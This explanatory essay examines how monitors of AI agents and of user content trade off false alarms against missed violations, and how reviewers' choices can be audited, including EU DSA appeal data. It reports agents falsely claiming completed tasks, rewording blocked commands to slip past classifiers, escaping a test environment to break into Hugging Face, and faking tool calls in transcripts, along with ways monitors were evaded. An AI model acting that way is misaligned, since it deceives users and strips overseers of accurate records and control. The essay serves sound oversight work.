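false positive rate < (base rate × recall × saving) ÷ [(1 − base rate) × cost of a false alarm]

where the saving is the average benefit of catching a violation. *RESCUE* shows how low this limit can be. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluated monitors that interrupt robots when a task seems to be failing. One monitor caught 88% of failures, and the researchers had chosen its threshold for a 5% false positive rate. On new tasks the rate was 7.25%, but the break-even rate was only about 1%, so the interruptions cost more than they saved. According to the formula, halving the cost of a false alarm would double the affordable rate.

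### Ranking what remains

If the monitor produces a useful score, an operator can rank cases by it and send reviewers as many as they have time for. The best scores don't always come from the largest model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies "false success", in which an agent claims to have finished a task but hasn't. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone through, but the database contains no refund.

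Advani used 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by agents from eight model families. The main detector was a small program that learned which words and short phrases distinguish false successes from real ones. The table compares it with the best language-model judge at different flag rates.

| Share of runs flagged | Detector: recall | Detector: precision | Judge: recall | Judge: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
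| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

At a 10% flag rate, the detector found 72% of false successes, and half of its flags were correct. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 13%, hardly better than the 10% that random flags would find. The detector took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for the judge.

The judge's higher precision at the two higher flag rates is misleading because false successes were more common in its set of cases. Dividing precision by lift (recall divided by the flag rate) gives the base rate, which is about 7% for the detector and 45% for the judge. Advani had assembled a smaller, more balanced set for the judges. If 7% of the judge's cases had been false successes, its precision at the threshold used for the 10% row would have been about 11%.

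The judges seem to have taken confident language as evidence of success, but false successes contain confident language too. Giving them the full task specification didn't help. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four older or smaller models, so current models might do better.

The detector's task may have been artificially easy, because Advani labelled false successes by searching the agents' final messages for phrases such as "successfully", and the detector was trained on those same messages. But hiding the 30 most telling words hardly changed the results, and a similar detector did well on a second benchmark where the labels came from a database and the detector used only the agent's calls to other software.

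Differences in vocabulary between businesses are a more practical problem. A detector trained on airline conversations did much worse on retail ones, and one trained on retail conversations did much worse on airline ones. The best version had an average AUROC of 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new business raised this to between 0.79 and 0.83. Advani recommends using the detector to choose which runs people should review, not letting it act on its own.

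### Learning from runs that are known to be safe

Labelled violations are often hard to get, but most operators can find some runs that are certainly safe. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses such runs to find false alarms among unreviewed flags. Positive-unlabeled learning trains a model on examples known to belong to one class, here safe runs, and on unlabelled examples from both classes.

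The researchers examined 510 alarms in four combinations of a monitor and a test set. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were false. Real and false alarms had such similar scores that no threshold separated them, so raising the threshold would have removed both.

The difficulty is that the known safe runs are ones the monitor did not flag, while the false alarms are safe runs that looked suspicious to it. A model that simply searched for alarms resembling the known safe runs might repeat the monitor's mistakes. Yan and colleagues deal with this in three steps:

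1. They train a classifier to distinguish the known safe runs from the flagged ones, then shift the safe examples towards the boundary between the two groups. The ranking model therefore learns from examples that look more like false alarms. It also puts less pressure on flagged runs that might be safe, so that they don't automatically sink in the ranking.
2. They train three ranking models from different random starting points and take the median position of each alarm. A single model then learns to reproduce this combined ranking.
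3. They adjust the ranking by comparing related groups of runs, with smaller changes where the three models probably disagree.

The method puts likely false alarms first, so that reviewers can confirm and clear them. It needed only 40 known safe runs for each combination. With time to review 5% of the alarms, or 27, reviewers would find about 23 false ones. They would find 17 using the best existing method of this type and 12 using the monitors' own scores, which was no better than the 13 or so they would find by choosing at random.

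Dismissing the alarms at the top of this ranking without reading them could bury real violations. In a larger test, only 638 of 4,054 alarms were false. The top 5% of the ranking, about 203 alarms, contained 94 of the false ones. Dismissing all 203 would have removed 15% of the false alarms, but also about 109 correct ones. The method found false alarms at nearly three times the rate expected by chance, but correct alarms were so much more common overall that they still made up more than half of the top 5%.

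If reviewers use the ranking in reverse and start with the alarms that look least like false ones, a violation that resembles safe work goes to the end of the queue, where a short-staffed team may never reach it. Yan and colleagues warn that a high rank does not certify an alarm as safe, and they leave the monitor's original decisions in force. An operator who follows this advice still has to review the whole queue eventually, so the method saves less work than the 5% result might suggest.

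### Making false alarms cheap

Even a 0.4% false positive rate would be a nuisance if every false alarm ended a session. At that rate, an agent that takes 250 harmless actions has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms are independent. Auto mode therefore returns the reason for a block to the agent, with an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, and a person has to step in only after repeated blocks.

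This works only because the cascade has removed most false alarms. At the first stage's rate of 8.5%, an agent would reach the limit of twenty blocks per session after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 at the full cascade's rate of 0.4%.

OpenAI's system works similarly. In the breakdown of 10,000 actions, the agent found a safer alternative after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Users would therefore have faced three interruptions instead of 720. The reviewing agent also denied 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test, though testers found ways to mislead it.

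A good explanation for a block can help an agent finish its task safely. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, a user asked an agent to update a database, but the command also deleted three tables. CAPER detected that the database had shrunk and blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update. With CAPER, agents safely completed 60.8% of the dangerous tasks with hidden harms, compared with 17.6% without any approval.

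Easy retries also help an agent that is trying to do something dangerous. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. Repeating the exact command would probably get the same result, but rewording it might not. That is why both companies limit the number of denials, and OpenAI also watches for attempts to game the reviewer.

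Handing repeated blocks to a person works only if someone is there, so Claude Code ends the process instead when it runs without a user interface. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. A series of false alarms shortly after it started could have left the whole night's work undone. Users can also reserve their attention for actions that are hard to undo. An engineer at Gusto leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each step, while a manager at Garner Health has stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people.

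### What a better monitor can't fix

Changing a monitor's threshold changes how many cases it flags but adds no information to the score. TS-Guard, one of the guardrails that Wu and colleagues tested, blocked 8.8% of the dangerous commands and 8.8% of their safe twins, so its blocks had a lift of 1. If a dangerous command and its safe twin get the same score, any threshold blocks both or neither. To separate them, the operator has to give the monitor information that differs between the two, such as the files each command changes.

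A better monitor can't narrow a rule that is too broad. For instance, a ban on running code from outside a project would also cover installing the software packages that most projects need. Anthropic had to write an exception into auto mode for packages that the project already lists as requirements.

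## How to check the choices reviewers make

Even with a selective monitor and a narrow rule, reviewers choose which flags to open and which violations deserve a response. An operator can measure how well they choose by sampling cases at random, giving the same case to two people, and planting test cases. Written criteria and appeals can then limit the choices.

### Random samples

The most basic check is to draw a random sample of flags and have someone examine them carefully. The share that turn out to be violations estimates the monitor's precision. The sample has to include flags that reviewers dismissed or never opened. If reviewers start with the most suspicious flags, a sample of only the cases they have closed will make the monitor look more precise than it is.

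If 30 of 200 randomly sampled flags are violations, precision is about 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 21%. That estimate is good enough for planning how many reviewers to hire. A monitor with very low precision needs a larger sample. Monitor A, the hypothetical monitor with 1.1% precision, would yield about two violations in 200 flags, which is consistent with a precision anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%.

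To look for misses, the operator draws from the cases that the monitor did not flag. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of these and find no violations. If a share p of all unflagged cases were violations, the chance of drawing 3,000 harmless ones in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.1%

The operator can therefore be 95% confident that violations make up less than about 0.1% of unflagged cases. (Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives nearly the same answer.)

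A monitor could miss more than half of all violations even if only 0.1% of the conversations it doesn't flag are violations. If it reads a million conversations and flags 10,000, of which 800 are violations, the other 990,000 could contain up to 990 more, so its recall could be as low as 45%.

For very rare and severe harms, the method is close to useless. If one conversation in a million contains a plan for a mass killing, a sample of 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of including one. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean reviews. At six minutes each, that is 300,000 hours, or a year's work for about 150 people. The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to 0.2%, and people are especially likely to miss things they rarely see.

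Operators can learn more from the same effort by sampling the runs where a missed violation would do the most damage. If only 30,000 agent runs had access to a company's most sensitive systems, and reviewers checked 3,000 of them and found no violations, the upper limit on missed violations in those runs would be about 30.

Anthropic has done some checking of this kind. According to its April 2026 risk update, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts to check the models that monitor training and score safety tests. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random, by text search or by other methods that didn't depend on a model's score, and did not see many important misses. But at six minutes per transcript, 50 hours would cover only 500 transcripts. Even if all 500 had been chosen at random and contained no misses, the miss rate could still have been 0.6%.

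### Second opinions and planted cases

An operator can test the monitor on a random sample of cases, but the result depends on who judges them. To measure how much, the operator can have two reviewers judge the same cases without seeing each other's verdicts.

Suppose two reviewers each escalate 10 of 100 flags. They both escalate four of them and both dismiss 84, so they agree on 88%. That sounds reassuring, but two people who each escalated a random tenth of the flags would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

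κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. At least one reviewer escalated 16 cases, and in 12 of those, the outcome for the user would have depended on which reviewer opened the file.

Kappa is hard to compare between queues because it depends on how often reviewers escalate flags. If both reviewers had escalated half of the flags and still agreed on 88%, kappa would have been 0.76. Kappa also doesn't show whether both reviewers made the same mistake. Two exhausted reviewers who dismiss all 100 flags agree perfectly, though kappa is then undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

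Planted cases can catch that failure because the operator knows the right answer in advance. The operator inserts realistic violations into ordinary traffic and follows each one through the monitor, any later filters, the queue and the reviewer's decision. Losses at each stage multiply, so many violations can be missed even when the monitor's own recall is excellent. If a company monitors 90% of its traffic, the monitor catches 90% of the violations in that traffic, a filter keeps 80% of those and reviewers recognise 60% of what remains, only 39% of violations lead to a correct decision.

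Reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted, and the planted cases should be rare. Adding many would raise the share of real violations in the queue, which makes people better at spotting violations than they are on a normal day.

The difficulty of the planted cases matters just as much. A staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's monitors. One monitor scored 14 out of 15 against attacks written by a model but close to zero against the best strategy a human had devised. An operator could honestly report either figure as the monitor's recall.

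### Testing selection for bias

None of these checks would reveal the bias at the hypothetical company whose reviewers worked European office hours. Someone would have to compare selection rates to see that reviewers opened 0.8% of the European flags and 0.2% of the Asian ones.

A difference in selection rates can have a good explanation, such as more serious violations in one region. A fair comparison therefore uses cases with the same type of violation, a similar score from the monitor and a similar potential for harm. However, an operator should be careful about matching users by their past violations. Europeans at this company have four times as many on record only because reviewers looked at them more often, so matching on those records would make the current bias look justified.

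An experiment gives clearer evidence. The operator can send copies of one case to different reviewers, changing only one detail, such as the user's country or the size of the account. If the verdicts differ consistently, that detail must be the cause.

Another common test compares hit rates, meaning the share of opened cases that turn out to be violations. If reviewers are prejudiced against a group, they will open its cases on thinner evidence and more of those cases should be harmless, so a lower hit rate is a sign of bias against that group. But this test would have found no bias at the company above, because its reviewers picked cases at random within each region and had a hit rate of 1.1% in both.

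Hit rates can also suggest bias where there is none. In this example, reviewers apply the same standard to both groups, opening every flag that has at least a 20% chance of being a violation.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags with a 25% chance of being a violation | 50 | 100 |
| Flags with a 75% chance of being a violation | 50 | 0 |
| Hit rate when reviewers open all of them | 50% | 25% |

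Reviewers seem to be harassing Group 2, but the hit rates differ only because Group 1 includes some blatant cases that pull up its average. Hit rates can also be equal when reviewers treat the groups differently. Suppose Group 2 had 100 flags with a 25% chance of being a hit and 100 with a 50% chance, and reviewers opened only the second hundred. Its hit rate would be 50%, the same as Group 1's, even though reviewers pursued Group 1 on evidence that they ignored in Group 2.

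Comparing hit rates can mislead because a hit rate is an average over all opened cases, while bias affects how weak a case a reviewer is still willing to open. It is better to compare cases near that threshold, or cases with the same score, as long as a given score means the same risk in both groups. The operator can also use random samples from each group to estimate how many violators it contains, then compare violators' chances of being sanctioned in the two groups. This requires records of the cases nobody pursued, which a company already has, though the defendants in *Armstrong* could not get them.

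### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

GovAI's 2026 assessment of offline monitoring found that outsiders cannot judge how well either company's system works overall. As far as GovAI knew, no other company had published anything about its offline monitoring of internal agents. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but not how often those attacks survive the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reported that its monitor had caught everything employees noticed for themselves, which may include only the obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies:

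1. report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment
2. report what fraction of planted attacks the pipeline sends to human review
3. report what fraction of those the reviewers escalate
4. report how long it takes to detect an attack
5. make planted attacks resemble the real attacks they are worried about.

Anthropic's April update partly addresses the second point. Staff inserted five attack transcripts into a day's traffic, and the second stage, which discards 95% of the flags it receives, surfaced four of them. This is the right kind of test, but with only five transcripts, the true rate at which the stage surfaces attacks could be from 28% to 99%. Anthropic did not run a similar test on the second stage that serves its other monitor. It also says it regularly changes the filters without checking whether they now discard more real problems.

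An earlier report, from February 2026, shows why the filters need checking. Anthropic's monitor was then raising about 10,000 flags a week. A filter removed common types of false alarm, another model summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts, or one for every 500 flags. Anthropic had tested the monitor, which caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks, but not the filter, which removed most of the flags. Both reports also acknowledge that Anthropic has not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations work.

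Even a tiny unmonitored share can include the most dangerous activity, which is a good reason to report coverage separately for each type of deployment, as GovAI suggests. OpenAI's coverage figure of more than 99.9% sounds better than Anthropic's varied sampling rates, but in July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that the monitors which read models' reasoning did not run on those tests. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to such tests.

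The records can also be wrong. When METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices, they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques for faking their tool calls, so the recorded commands no longer matched what the agents did. Even a careful reviewer with clear criteria would reach the wrong verdict on a falsified transcript.

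None of GovAI's five recommendations concerns false alarms. A company could score perfectly on the second recommendation by sending every transcript to human review. The planted attacks in the third would reveal this problem only if reviewers encountered them in their normal, overloaded queue. Companies should also publish the precision of the flags that reach people and the number of flags that nobody reads. OpenAI could include similar counts for users' conversations in its planned Community Safety Report.

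*Embedded Assessments* proposes that independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Evaluators could then run traffic through the live monitors, count the flags that filters discard, and check how past flags were handled. The paper recommends continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting evaluators. METR's three weeks at Anthropic revealed a bug that left sub-agents' calls unmonitored, but METR's account doesn't mention any check of escalation and review, the stages where people make the choices.

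Such work takes time and money. The Hugging Face investigation was planned as two days on site but took six, and using AI tools to analyse some 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries cost about $400,000.

### Limits on reviewers' choices

Measurement shows where reviewers make bad choices, and a few rules can limit their discretion. The first is to write down what reviewers should look for, preferably with examples of borderline cases. Cases on which two reviewers disagreed are a good source.

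Reviewers should also record their reasons for both dismissals and sanctions. If only one requires an explanation, tired reviewers will choose the other more often. A short record of which rule applied, which facts mattered and how serious the case was would let a supervisor tell a harmless case from a real violation that the reviewer considered too minor to pursue.

Where the monitor's scores can't separate the flags, the fairest way to choose is at random. This would not help reviewers find more violations, but a flag's chance of review would no longer depend on the time of day. If the company with the office-hours problem drew its 400 daily reviews at random from all 80,000 flags, about 200 would come from each region. Even an operator with a good ranking should set aside some reviews for random flags, say 40 of the 400. These provide a running estimate of precision and sometimes turn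 up a violation that the ranking had put near the bottom.

Finally, people who face a sanction need notice of it and a way to challenge it. European Union law requires online platforms to provide both, so there is now some evidence of how well this works.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a service that restricts someone's content or account must give that person "a clear and specific statement of reasons". *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records of decisions should contain, lists what the statement must include: the restriction, the facts behind it, the rule that the content broke, any use of automation, and how to challenge the decision. Online platforms also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database.

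Users can complain to the platform, which must not decide complaints by automated means alone. They can also take the dispute to an independent body certified under the law, which costs them little or nothing. The body's decisions are not binding, and platforms only have to engage with it in good faith.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users used these rights to appeal 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed 30% of them. The 30% isn't an error rate for all moderation decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, and many with a good case never bother. Appeals are still clearly worthwhile, since they led to almost 50 million reversals. In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' decisions enforced their own terms rather than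 national or EU law, so the companies could narrow most of the rules involved.

Independent review works less well, mainly because the reviewers often don't get to see the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, which rules on disputes between users and platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72% of them, the platform never supplied the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. When it did see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The table shows how much this varied by type of dispute.

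| Dispute | Eligible cases | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left content up | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | Over 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Independent review is therefore weakest for the most serious sanction. The 35% figure can't be applied to the thousands of suspensions the centre never saw, since platforms may have supplied content mainly where it supported them. Counting default rulings as victories would be just as misleading, because the centre would then appear to have overturned 88% of the decisions it handled, most of them without looking at any posts.

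A favourable ruling may also change nothing. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. Cases ended in line with its recommendation almost 90% of the time at TikTok but about 13% of the time at Meta's platforms. Users got what they had asked for in 69% of cases at TikTok and under 7% at Meta. Two of the five authors work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in a larger role for such bodies. The gap between the platforms is too large for that interest to explain, but the kinds of cases users bring may differ between platforms.

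The public records also have problems. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the eight largest social networks in the EU after new rules standardised their reporting. All eight had faults in formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, and some gave conflicting information in different reports. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) cites earlier work finding that platforms formally comply but omit many optional details that would make the database useful.

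Enforcement has been slow. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that people appealing on Facebook and Instagram could not explain themselves or submit evidence, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*. If an appeal includes no explanation, the second reviewer has only the information the first one had. In January 2026 a European Parliament question, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, asked how the Commission enforces the ban on fully automated complaint decisions.

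Meta's promises to improve became legally binding on 30 November 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that the company has four months to simplify reporting and appeals. Users will reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls the improvements superficial and notes that unjustified account suspensions remain a problem.

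Even if platforms gave a proper statement of reasons every time, reviewers could still choose posts unequally. The statement explains why a post broke a rule, but not why a reviewer opened that post and ignored similar ones. Regulators could partly address this by requiring platforms to publish how many flags they leave unreviewed and how they choose which ones to review.

### Objections to more checking

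Publishing details about a monitor can help people or AI agents evade it. Anthropic admits that its offline monitoring relies "to a significant extent on security by obscurity", and it removed descriptions of known weaknesses from the public version of its April update. The risk of evasion is a strong reason to withhold exact thresholds, monitor instructions and exploitable gaps in coverage, which evaluators inside the company can examine in confidence. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the monitor's precision, the number of unread flags or the share of planted attacks that reach a reviewer, because these figures reveal little about how to get past the monitor.

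Privacy is a harder problem, because random audits require reading the records of people nobody suspects. An audit that finds no violations in 3,000 unflagged conversations still involves reading 3,000 innocent people's messages. Even internal monitoring has this problem. In its February report, Anthropic says that a small minority of employees opted out, in some cases because they worked with user data that the monitor couldn't yet protect adequately.

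An operator can make an audit less intrusive by removing names, showing reviewers only as much of a conversation as they need, and forbidding them to use the audit for any other purpose. It could also sample only people who have agreed, but violators would be unlikely to agree. For ordinary spam, a smaller sample and a looser bound may be better. Intrusive audits are easier to justify for company-run agents with access to critical systems than for people's private chats.

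Rigid criteria can also force a reviewer to punish someone whose conduct was plainly harmless in context, and the case for discretion in law enforcement applies here too. Written criteria can allow for such cases by letting reviewers depart from them if they give a reason and a second person agrees. Departures in one case out of 50 are probably genuine exceptions, but if reviewers depart from the criteria in every third case, they are already following a different rule and the operator should rewrite the criteria.
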